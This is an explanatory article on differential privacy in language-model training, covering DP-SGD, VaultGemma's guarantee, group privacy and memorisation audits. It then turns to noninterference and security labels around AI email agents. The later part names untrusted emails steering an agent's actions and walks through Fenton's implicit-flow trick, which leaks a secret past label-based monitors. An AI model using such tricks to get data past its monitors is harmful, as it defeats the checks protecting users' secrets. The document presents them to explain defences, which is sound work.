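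*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) describes the general method. The sensitivity of a calculation is the most that one record can change its result, and the method adds noise in proportion to it. Private training of large models uses the same method.

### What an adversary gains

Suppose an adversary wants to know whether a certain patient's notes were in the training data. They already know every other record, and they see an output o. Let D be the dataset with her notes and D′ the one without. By Bayes' rule,

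odds after seeing o = odds before × Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o].

If we ignore δ, the fraction is at most e^ε, so at ε = 2 the odds rise by a factor of at most 7.4. If an adversary initially thought membership was 50% likely, the odds go from 1 to 1 to at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. If the adversary initially thought it was 1% likely, the odds go from 1 to 99 to at most 7.4 to 99, or about 7%.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | From 50% to at most | From 1% to at most |
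|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

This calculation does not depend on the adversary's skill or computing power. An adversary who knows that the patient is in the data and wants to learn which of two diagnoses her notes contain can gain more. Changing one version of her record into the other takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the odds can grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε), or about 55 at ε = 2. In both cases, the starting odds must already include whatever the other patients' records reveal about her, as the study revealed Mary's risk.

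The table also shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε grows. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for machine learning, though they admit that the factor of 22,026 at ε = 10 "might seem dubious". They defend the higher figure with experiments in which even large values of ε made training data much harder to extract, and with the hope that better proofs will show the true ε to be lower. These arguments support training with a large ε over training with no protection, but they don't establish a stronger worst-case guarantee. The guarantee at ε = 10 would still allow a well-informed adversary to become almost certain that a particular patient was in the data.

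### Why unlimited queries and open weights don't matter

Nothing that anyone does with a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, provided they don't use the original data again. This property, known as post-processing, has a short proof. Let f be any function applied to the output of M, and let T be any set of results of f. Let S be the set of outputs o for which f(o) is in T. Then

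Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S]
≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ
= e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

If f makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each way they could turn out, and therefore on average.

When M is the training program, its output is the full set of weights. The proof already assumes the adversary has this output, so publishing the weights gives the adversary nothing new. The model's answers are a function of the weights, however many questions an adversary asks and even if each question depends on earlier answers. Future attacks on the model will also be functions of the weights. Splitting a request over several conversations can defeat even a perfect filter on single outputs, but it doesn't weaken this guarantee, which covers all the conversations together.

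The same argument covers consequences outside the computer. Dwork gives the example of an insurer that consults the database before deciding whether to cover a woman. If the insurer would refuse her with probability 1% when her record is absent, then at ε = 0.1 it would refuse her with probability at most about 1.1% when her record is present.

If the clinic lets the finished model look up patients' notes while it answers questions, the answers use the original data again, so they are not post-processing. The guarantee also doesn't protect anything a user types into the prompt. Developers can instead leave the training unchanged and add noise to each prediction, but Ponomareva and colleagues note that such systems have to limit the number of predictions because each one draws on the private data again.

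### Repeated use and groups of records

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) illustrates the danger of releasing statistics repeatedly with the example of an employer that regularly receives counts of how many employees are getting prenatal care. Each count seems harmless on its own, but if the count rises by one on the day a new employee joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant.

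Differential privacy limits this kind of leakage through composition. If k procedures use the same data with independent randomness, and procedure i is (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private, then all of their outputs together are

(ε_1 + … + ε_k, δ_1 + … + δ_k)-differentially private.

For δ = 0, the ε values add because the probability of a series of independent outputs is the product of their probabilities. Each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_i), so the product changes by a factor of at most e raised to the sum of the ε_i. The result still holds if someone chooses each procedure after seeing the earlier outputs. A clinic that trains two models on the same patients, each with ε = 2, therefore guarantees only ε = 4 overall, and the largest factor by which the odds can change rises from 7.4 to 55. Two hospitals that share a patient can add their values in the same way, even if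 they haven't coordinated.

Steinke shows that the simple sum is the best possible bound if δ must be zero. In his example, which releases k counts with Laplace noise, some outputs reach the maximum factor, but only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 1/2^k. A small δ allows the analyst to ignore such unlikely outputs, and the total ε then grows roughly with the square root of k when the individual ε values are small. A training run with thousands of steps needs this slower growth for its guarantee to be useful.

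Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. One can get from a dataset with k of a person's records to the dataset without them by removing one record at a time, and each removal costs a factor of e^ε. An (ε, δ) guarantee for single records therefore implies

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)

for any group of k records. Ponomareva and colleagues work out a case in which each user contributes up to 20 examples. Training with ε = 2 and a minute δ of 10^−24 for each example gives ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10^−6 for each user. A factor of e^40 protects nobody.

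Ronaghi and colleagues used family-practice notes, with an average of 14 per patient. If a developer trained on them with ε = 2 for each note, the implied guarantee for a patient with 14 notes would be ε = 28. The formula also applies to relatives or other people whose records reveal something about each other. Dwork does not consider this weakening a defect, because a database that revealed nothing about large groups would be useless.

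### DP-SGD, step by step

Models learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the program calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight, each measuring how a small change in that weight would change the model's error on the example. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average error, and repeats this many times.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which limits the influence of each example at every step of training. Adding noise to the finished weights would be the most direct way to make the trained model private, but it requires knowing how far one example could have moved them, and nobody has a useful limit on that for a large network.

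1. **Sampling.** The program includes each of the N training examples in the current step independently with probability q. With 60,000 examples and q = 0.01, a step uses about 600.
2. **Per-example gradients.** It calculates a separate gradient g for every example in the sample. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. **Clipping.** It replaces each g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is a fixed limit. If C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) is short enough to stay as it is.
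4. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds to each coordinate an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. It divides the result by qN, the expected size of the sample, and updates the weights.
5. **Accounting.** From q, σ and the number of steps T, it calculates the total ε for a chosen δ.

The model can still learn because noise that hides one example need not hide what many examples have in common. If σ = 4, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 4C, while a single example contributes at most C. If all 600 examples pull in the same direction, they can contribute up to 600C. The model can therefore learn a pattern that appears in thousands of patients' notes, even though the noise hides one that appears in only a single patient's notes.

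A low limit C distorts the average gradient, while a high one requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

Sampling strengthens the guarantee because any given example is absent from most steps, and the adversary doesn't know which ones. With δ = 0 and q = 0.01, a step that has ε = 1 for the examples in its sample has an ε of about 0.017 for the whole dataset.

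The accounting relies on the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the probability ratio in the membership calculation. The losses from successive steps add up, but they are random, and some of them point the adversary towards the wrong answer. Large totals are therefore rare. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which calculates a bound on the moments of each step's loss (averages that give heavy weight to large values), adds up their logarithms, and derives from the sum how likely the total loss is to exceed ε. Up to a constant, the result is

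ε ≈ q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / σ.

For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10^−5 and 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, and the moments accountant gives 1.26. The limit on the change in odds falls from a factor of about 11,000 to about 3.5. The training and the noise are the same in both cases, and only the proof has improved. A stated ε is thus an upper limit on the leakage, and the actual leakage may be lower. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, to 2.55, as the square root in the formula implies.

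Abadi and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, a network trained without differential privacy reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On colour photographs of ships, cats and other subjects, accuracy was about 80% without differential privacy and 73% at ε = 8.

### Why the proof does not depend on the network

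The analysis of one step holds the current weights fixed and compares two datasets that differ by one example. The other examples contribute the same in both cases. The extra example is sampled with probability q, and then it adds a vector of length at most C to the sum. Otherwise, the two sums have the same distribution.

The noise has the same spread in every direction, so one can rotate the coordinate axes until this vector lies along the first of them. In all the other coordinates the two cases are then identical. Measured in units of C, the comparison is now between two distributions of a single number:

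- without the example, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ
- with it, the same distribution with probability 1 − q, and one with mean at most 1 and the same standard deviation with probability q.

The guarantee does not depend on the number of weights. In the lemma that Abadi and colleagues prove, the gradient (after division by C) can be any function of an example, as long as the function's output has length at most 1. Clipping ensures this whatever the function is, so the guarantee would be the same even if the network were badly designed or designed by the adversary.

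The proof also doesn't depend on how the network behaves or whether training succeeds. Each step uses weights that depend on all the earlier steps, in ways nobody can predict for a large model. But the bound for a single step holds whatever the current weights are, and composition allows each step to depend on the outputs of the earlier ones. By contrast, Ponomareva and colleagues describe older methods that add noise to the finished weights or to the error function. These have proofs only for simple models with well-behaved error functions, and most of them require training to reach the best possible weights, which large networks don't do.

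For the same reasons, the adversary can be very strong. Abadi and colleagues allow an adversary who knows the training method, has the trained weights and controls all the training data except the record under attack.

The size of the network does affect how well the model works. The program adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights, it is about 32,000 times σC. Whether this ruins the model depends on the problem. In the experiments on handwritten digits, adding more units didn't reduce accuracy, and Abadi and colleagues suggest that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

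### What the training program must get right

The proof requires that each example's gradient depend only on that example and the current weights. Some common components, such as batch normalisation, violate this. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the batch, so one patient's notes can change the gradients of the other examples, and clipping her own gradient no longer limits her total influence.

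Private data can also leak outside the training loop. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary, the set of tokens it divides text into, from a sample of text. If the sample includes the private notes, an unusual surname could become a token. Developers also tend to train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best one. That choice depends on the private data, so the privacy accounting has to include it.

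Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, say that DP-SGD is hard to implement correctly and efficiently at the scale of modern models. They present a library of ready-made components, which Google used to train its language model VaultGemma. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is differentially private, so developers need to build a program to which the proof is known to apply, and such components help them do this.

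Picking training examples independently at random is awkward when a dataset doesn't fit in memory, so many developers shuffle the data and go through it in order. The known guarantees for shuffling are weaker than those for sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues report that researchers often shuffle their data but publish the ε that sampling would have given them, which is lower than anyone has proved for the training they ran.

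## Differential privacy in language models: results, cost and coverage

In September 2025 Google published the weights of VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest models previously trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of parameters. Anyone can download VaultGemma and attack it in any way they like, so it is a good test of what the guarantee covers in practice and how much it reduces a model's performance.

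### VaultGemma's guarantee and performance

Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), lists the settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion |
| Training text | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Privacy unit | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10^−10 |

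If we ignore δ, an adversary who thinks it 50% likely that Google trained on a certain sequence can become at most 88% sure. The δ offers less protection than it seems to, because it is roughly one divided by the number of sequences (13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion), and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a value far below that. This matters less with normally distributed noise.

The batches are very large because the noise added at each step is large. With a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 19,400C (31,600 × 0.614 × C), where C is the clipping limit. A batch of 1,000 sequences can contribute at most 1,000C, far less than the noise, while a batch of 518,000 can contribute up to 518,000C, though in practice the gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Over 100,000 steps, the program processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes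 through the training text.

Google also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text. The researchers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing differences of up to 10%. VaultGemma reproduced none of the samples, while all the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some. The proof already limits memorisation of a sequence that occurs once, so the test matters more for text that occurs several times, where the proof is weaker.

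The cost shows in standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
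| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Gemma 3 1B is an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019. Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2 scores higher than the private model on three of the six tests both took, and guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Challenge. GPT-2 also scores higher than Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge, so the scores may not all come from the same test set-up. The private model's largest gap to Gemma 3 is in trivia, which depends most on remembering particular facts.

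VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released language model with fully private pretraining. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) still used it as their example of differential privacy at production scale.

### How batch size, computation and data buy back accuracy

McKenna and colleagues studied how a developer should allocate a limited amount of computation. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, using 18 levels of noise. They could predict the error from the size of the model, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier σ divided by the batch size B and measures the noise in the average gradient.

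A larger batch lowers the ratio only up to a point. The approximate formula for DP-SGD was ε ≈ q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / σ, where T is the number of steps. The sampling probability q is B/N for a dataset of N records. Substituting this and rearranging gives

σ/B ≈ √(T × log(1/δ)) / (N × ε).

The batch size cancels out of this formula. A larger batch spreads the noise over more examples, but it also uses each example more often, so the program must add more noise to keep the same ε. Where the formula holds, only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps will lower the ratio. But the formula fails when σ is small. With small batches, σ can't fall much further, because too little noise would expose an example in any step that used it, so doubling the batch nearly halves the ratio. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 suggests that Google was still in this low-noise range and that a bigger computing budget would have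 improved accuracy.

McKenna and colleagues found that increasing computation, data or ε alone brings diminishing returns, while increasing them together keeps helping. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, extra computation brought little further benefit beyond about 10^20 arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million weights, whereas ordinary training has no limit this early.

Private models should also be much smaller than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. For 10^22 operations, the best private model has about 10^8 weights and the best ordinary model about 10^10. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, while McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 for private training with ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma used about 53,000. In their comparisons, choosing the configuration well reduced the computation needed by a factor of 5 to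 100, so some of the poor results in earlier work probably came from settings designed for ordinary training.

These laws come from small models of a different kind, but they may extend further. The VaultGemma team fitted its own version before training and predicted the final error to within 1%. The harder limit may be data. McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting text from a billion people to train a billion-weight model optimally at ε ≈ 10. Google managed with ε = 2 because it protected 12.7 billion sequences instead of people.

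### Rare facts and invented ones

Google warns VaultGemma's users that the model is not a knowledge base. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the problem by giving models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asking them to write the articles. Another language model split the results into single claims and checked each against the real article. The average percentages of supported claims were:

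| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 51.9 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 26.6 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, even though its training data probably included them and GPT-2's could not have, since Wikipedia's editors created them after 2020. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and the Gemma models may have causes other than differential privacy, because no model trained without it matches VaultGemma exactly. Gemma 2 2B, for example, learned from the same mixture of text but is twice as large. The automatic checker also agreed only moderately with human judges about which claims had support.

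Private fine-tuning (training an existing model further with DP-SGD) had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on new Wikipedia articles. On the AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims had support after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before any fine-tuning the figure was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics.

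They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact occurred. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 or below even that was not enough. These thresholds won't carry over directly to a model like VaultGemma, whose huge batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. But noise should still make rare facts harder to learn, because DP-SGD treats a public fact that occurs in one sequence exactly like a secret that does.

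Privacy therefore requires some ignorance of rare facts, but it does not require a model to make things up instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. Developers could train the finished model on public examples to express uncertainty. This would not weaken the guarantee, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. Ramesh and colleagues did not test such training, but they expect it to reduce the problem without removing it.

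### When a secret occurs more than once

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally state it. This is desirable for facts like the boiling point of water, but it can expose private information, such as a home address that appears on a dozen websites.

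The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A long document also fills several sequences, and a secret may occur in many different documents.

If an outcome has probability p without k particular sequences, group privacy limits its probability to at most

e^(kε) × p + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

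with them. The last part equals δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). Once it reaches 1, the bound is empty, because no probability exceeds 1 anyway. For VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^−10, the result is:

| Sequences with the secret | ε for the group | Largest factor | Added allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10^−10 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9.2 × 10^−10 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 3.8 × 10^−7 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10^−5 |
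| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | 3.4 |

At 13 copies, the bound no longer rules anything out. The simpler formula k × e^(kε) × δ is looser and reaches that point at 11. In practice, the protection is gone well before 13 copies, because at seven the bound already allows an outcome with a probability of one in a million to become certain.

A direct analysis of DP-SGD can give tighter guarantees than this generic formula. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, calculates the guarantee for a group from how many of its members are likely to be in each batch. For a typical image-classification run, the resulting ε grew almost in proportion to the group's size, while the ε from the generic formula grew exponentially. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) reports that, for groups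 of 16, a direct analysis permitted more than 1,000 training steps, while the generic formula permitted fewer than 100.

Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for VaultGemma. It would probably keep the bound from becoming vacuous at 13 copies, but it would not make the bound useful. Ganesh treats k times the single-record ε as a lower limit for a group of k records, so ε would still be at least about 26 for 13 copies.

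Leakage in experiments is much lower than these bounds permit. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models, including VaultGemma, on data with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each occurring between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text before each item and checked whether the models produced it. After ordinary fine-tuning, two of the models revealed at least half of the items that occurred ten times. Clipping without noise delayed the leakage but did not reliably stop it. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models revealed any of the items, even those that occurred 50 times.

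At those settings, the generic bound gives no meaningful guarantee for a secret with four or more copies. The proof allows for an adversary who sees the weights after every step and for gradients that all point in the most revealing direction, whereas Noor and colleagues simulated an attacker who could only prompt the finished model. Their result is good evidence of protection against that kind of attack. Like a failed prompt injection, though, it doesn't rule out other attacks on a secret with 50 copies.

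### Secrets that do not fit into one record

A developer can choose a larger privacy unit. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's text together is better when it is clear which text belongs to whom. A clinic can do this because each note has a patient's name on it, but Google's web text had no such labels.

Even a perfect record of who wrote each text would not fully solve the problem, because people write about each other. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Hannah Brown and colleagues argued that differential privacy needs clear borders between records, which private information in language lacks. Whether a sentence is private also depends on who said it to whom. They concluded that developers should train language models only on text meant for public use. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani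 and colleagues give the example of parents who discuss a sensitive fact about their child in emails. Protecting the child's own text does not protect that fact. Medical data can also reveal facts about a patient's relatives, since many conditions are hereditary or contagious.

This objection is right about what people want from privacy, but the theorem still holds. The guarantee applies to a stated set of records, and a developer who describes it as protection for every secret in the data is overclaiming. Group privacy gives a weaker guarantee for secrets that a few people share, and a clinic could treat a household as one record. The guarantee is useless for a rumour that thousands of people have repeated, and no choice of unit would protect that rumour without also hiding ordinary public knowledge. Brown and colleagues' alternative also has a drawback, because text intended for public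 use contains few clinic notes.

Differential privacy also does not cover what a model infers about its users from their prompts. If a woman asks for help with a letter and mentions her insulin pump, the model can infer from general medical knowledge that she has diabetes.

Protecting a person whose information appears in a prompt would require a separate mechanism. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses local differential privacy, which randomises the data before anyone else receives it, as in randomised response. Adding this noise to a prompt makes the request harder for the model to interpret. If the guarantee is defined for a single character, ε is also ten times as large for a ten-letter name, which makes the guarantee for the whole name weaker.

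### Private fine-tuning of public models

Few organisations could afford to repeat VaultGemma's training. Most take a model that a company has trained on web text and fine-tune it with DP-SGD on their own records. The guarantee then covers the clinic's notes but not the web text.

In a 2024 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to calling models private when they are pretrained on web data and then privately fine-tuned, because the web contains personal information, often posted without people's consent, and a model may repeat it. They also questioned the tests on which the method does well. If a test dataset resembles the web, the pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs, so the result may be a poor guide to performance on hospital records. And since the best pretrained models are too large for most people's own devices, relying on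 them may mean sending more private data to companies. VaultGemma's developers cite this paper when they warn that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, and their model is one answer to the objection about web text.

Another answer is to state precisely what the guarantee covers. The proof for DP-SGD works for any starting weights, so the guarantee for the clinic's notes holds even if the original model has memorised much of its web training data. It doesn't protect a patient whose notes were already in that data, or people whose blog posts were. Sinha and colleagues accordingly define the aim of their tools as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

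Private fine-tuning also lowers accuracy. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as still substantial. They reduce it by updating only the layers that tolerate noise well. Choosing layers with the private data would use up part of the privacy budget each time, so they generate synthetic data privately once and use it to choose the layers. For one small model at ε = 5, average accuracy on language tests rose from about 65% to 67%.

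### Whether accuracy and privacy must conflict

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue more broadly that no large model can be both highly accurate and private. Large models learn from the text of many very different users, and the researchers think the best results require memorising much of it. They also argue that private training is unlikely to be easier than privately estimating an average, because training repeatedly averages vectors that come from these users. There are lower limits on the error of such private estimates.

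Suppose N users each contribute a vector with d coordinates and a length of at most Δ. For any differentially private estimate of the average, there is a dataset on which the expected squared error is at least about

d × Δ² / N²,

apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on ε and δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d, which turns this into d²/N². Accuracy then requires many more users than weights, and there are not enough people on Earth for a model with trillions of weights.

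VaultGemma shows a way around the theorem's conclusion without contradicting the theorem. DP-SGD clips every gradient to at most length C, however many weights the model has, so Δ does not grow. The error of the average then depends on d/N², so the batch size has to be large compared with √d instead of d. For a billion weights, √d is about 31,600, and Google used batches of 518,000 sequences. However, clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and these often come from unusual text, so the conflict returns as lower accuracy on rare data.

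The inference from averaging to language models is also weaker than it looks. A method that could privately solve every learning problem would have to solve the hardest averaging problems, but a language model has to solve only one problem, on data that may be far from the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that private learning is much easier when users are similar. The benchmarks, the scaling laws and the tests of factual knowledge support their prediction that privacy reduces accuracy. Whether their stronger claim holds, that large models cannot achieve good accuracy with privacy, depends on how much accuracy counts as good.

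*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a limit on how little noise DP-SGD can use. For one pass through shuffled data in M steps, either the noise multiplier σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or an adversary has a considerable advantage in telling whether a record was in the data. VaultGemma took about 25,000 steps per pass, which gives a threshold of about 0.22. Below that threshold, an adversary could achieve false-positive and false-negative rates of at most about 27% each. The same limit applies, up to a constant factor, to the independent sampling that Google used for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is well above 0.22, so the theorem doesn't rule out its guarantee, but it does show that better privacy accounting can't make almost noiseless training private.

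### Errors in the program and in the accounting

A mistake in DP-SGD is hard to notice because a program that adds too little noise produces a better model. VaultGemma's training ran on 2,048 chips, which processed each batch in 64 rounds and added a share of the noise in every round. If the shares had been too small, the model's benchmark scores would have improved, but its privacy guarantee would have been false.

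According to Ertan and van Dijk, most practical implementations shuffle their data but still report the ε for independent sampling. Google's engineers also began with ordinary batches, but switched to independent sampling before training VaultGemma. Independent sampling makes the batch size vary, and the hardware needs fixed sizes, so the program pads small batches with blanks and trims large ones. The chips had room for 524,288 sequences per step, almost nine standard deviations above the average batch, so the program would almost never have had to trim one. The privacy accounting includes the effect of trimming.

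The accounting software can fail too. Ganesh found that a widely used library sometimes reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records, because the calculation needed a δ too small for the computer to handle reliably. This error is conservative, since it overstates the privacy loss.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 also leaves out the tokenizer, because it covers only the training run, given a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the same tokenizer as Google's earlier models, and *VaultGemma* describes it as non-private. Any leak through its 256,000 tokens is probably tiny compared with what an ordinary model memorises.

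## Noninterference: the definition and how labels enforce it around a model

Differential privacy has to let training records have some influence on the model, because a model that learned nothing from them would be useless. The software around an email agent can be stricter, because a stranger's message doesn't need to affect where the agent sends the company's mail. Noninterference requires that the message have no effect on where that mail goes.

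### Comparing two runs

Early models of computer security set rules about who may open which file. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* points out that one of them, the Bell–LaPadula model, describes mechanisms that prevent illegal flows of information but does not define what the absence of such flows means. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition. They considered a system that receives commands from several users and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands w, and let w′ be the same sequence without the commands of a group A. Group A does not interfere with user b if, for every w,

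what b sees after w = what b sees after w′.

Computer scientists at the research institute SRI developed the theory of noninterference. SRI reports that the theory became a formal basis for military systems that hold material at several levels of secrecy.

For a program P with a secret input s and a public input p, the same idea gives the confidentiality form:

view(P(s, p)) = view(P(s′, p)) for all s, s′ and p,

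where "view" is the part of the output that a given observer can see. The integrity form replaces secret data with untrusted data. For an untrusted input u and a trusted input t,

actions(P(u, t)) = actions(P(u′, t)) for all u, u′ and t,

where "actions" are the consequential things the program does, such as sending an email or paying a bill. For the email agent, the first form could keep the payroll file from affecting what outsiders receive, and the second covers strangers' messages.

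If P makes random choices, the two sides must have the same probability distribution. This is the differential privacy inequality with ε and δ both zero. Such a strict requirement is practical because it only prevents certain inputs from affecting certain outputs, and the user's own request can still influence every output.

*Mathematical Models of Computer Security* explains that a list of forbidden behaviours can't replace this definition. Suppose the agent emails a stranger the word "Tuesday". Nobody can tell from that run alone whether it leaked the user's private calendar, because the answer depends on what the agent would have sent if the calendar had been different. A monitor observes only the run that happens. To enforce noninterference, it needs a conservative record, such as labels, of everything in that run that could have been different with a different calendar.

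### Labels and how they combine

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in an order and letting information move only upwards in it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use the four labels that one can form from two tags, S for secret and U for untrusted:

- **no tags**: public and trusted, such as the user's request
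- **S**: secret and trusted, such as the company's payroll
- **U**: public and untrusted, such as a web page
- **S and U**: secret and untrusted, such as a private email from a stranger.

Data may flow to any place whose label includes all of the data's tags. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the tags of both. A report that draws on the payroll and a web page is therefore secret and untrusted, even if only one sentence comes from the web page.

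Labels can also name people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. Labels for trustworthiness can list who may have written something. If the two lists named possible writers instead, the combined text's label would list all four people, because any of them could have influenced it.

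### Copies and branches

An explicit flow copies protected data, perhaps after some calculation:

```
salary = read_payroll("Ana")
message = "Salary: " + salary
send(stranger, message)
```

The software labels the salary as secret when the program reads it. The message inherits that label on the second line, so the software blocks the third line.

In an implicit flow, the program copies nothing secret, but a secret determines which instructions run:

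```
message = "no"
if salary > 100000: message = "yes"
send(stranger, message)
```

The usual remedy is a program-counter label, which tracks the program's current position. While the program is inside a branch that depends on a secret, everything it writes is labeled secret. If Ana earns more than 100,000, the message is labeled secret and the software blocks the email. But if she earns less, the assignment never runs, so the message keeps its public label and the stranger receives "no".

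A second branch lets the secret out in both cases. J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974, and Garby and colleagues credit Denning with rewriting it as ordinary code, roughly as follows:

```
a = true; b = true
if secret: a = false
if a: b = false
send(stranger, b)
```

If the secret is true, a becomes false and gets a secret label, so the program skips the third line and b stays true and public. If the secret is false, a stays true and public, and the program sets b to false, also with a public label. Either way, b equals the secret, and the software lets b through.

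One solution is to analyse both branches before the program runs and label b according to everything either branch could do. Another is to stop the program whenever it is about to change a public variable inside a secret branch. With the second method, Fenton's program stops on its second line if the secret is true and sends "false" otherwise. The program then never sends a true secret, but a stranger who notices that no email has arrived can still infer that the secret was true.

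The same problem exists for untrusted data. If a program pays a fixed bill whenever a stranger's email contains the word "urgent", no text from the email reaches the bank, but the stranger decides whether the payment happens.

### Why the model's output takes every label

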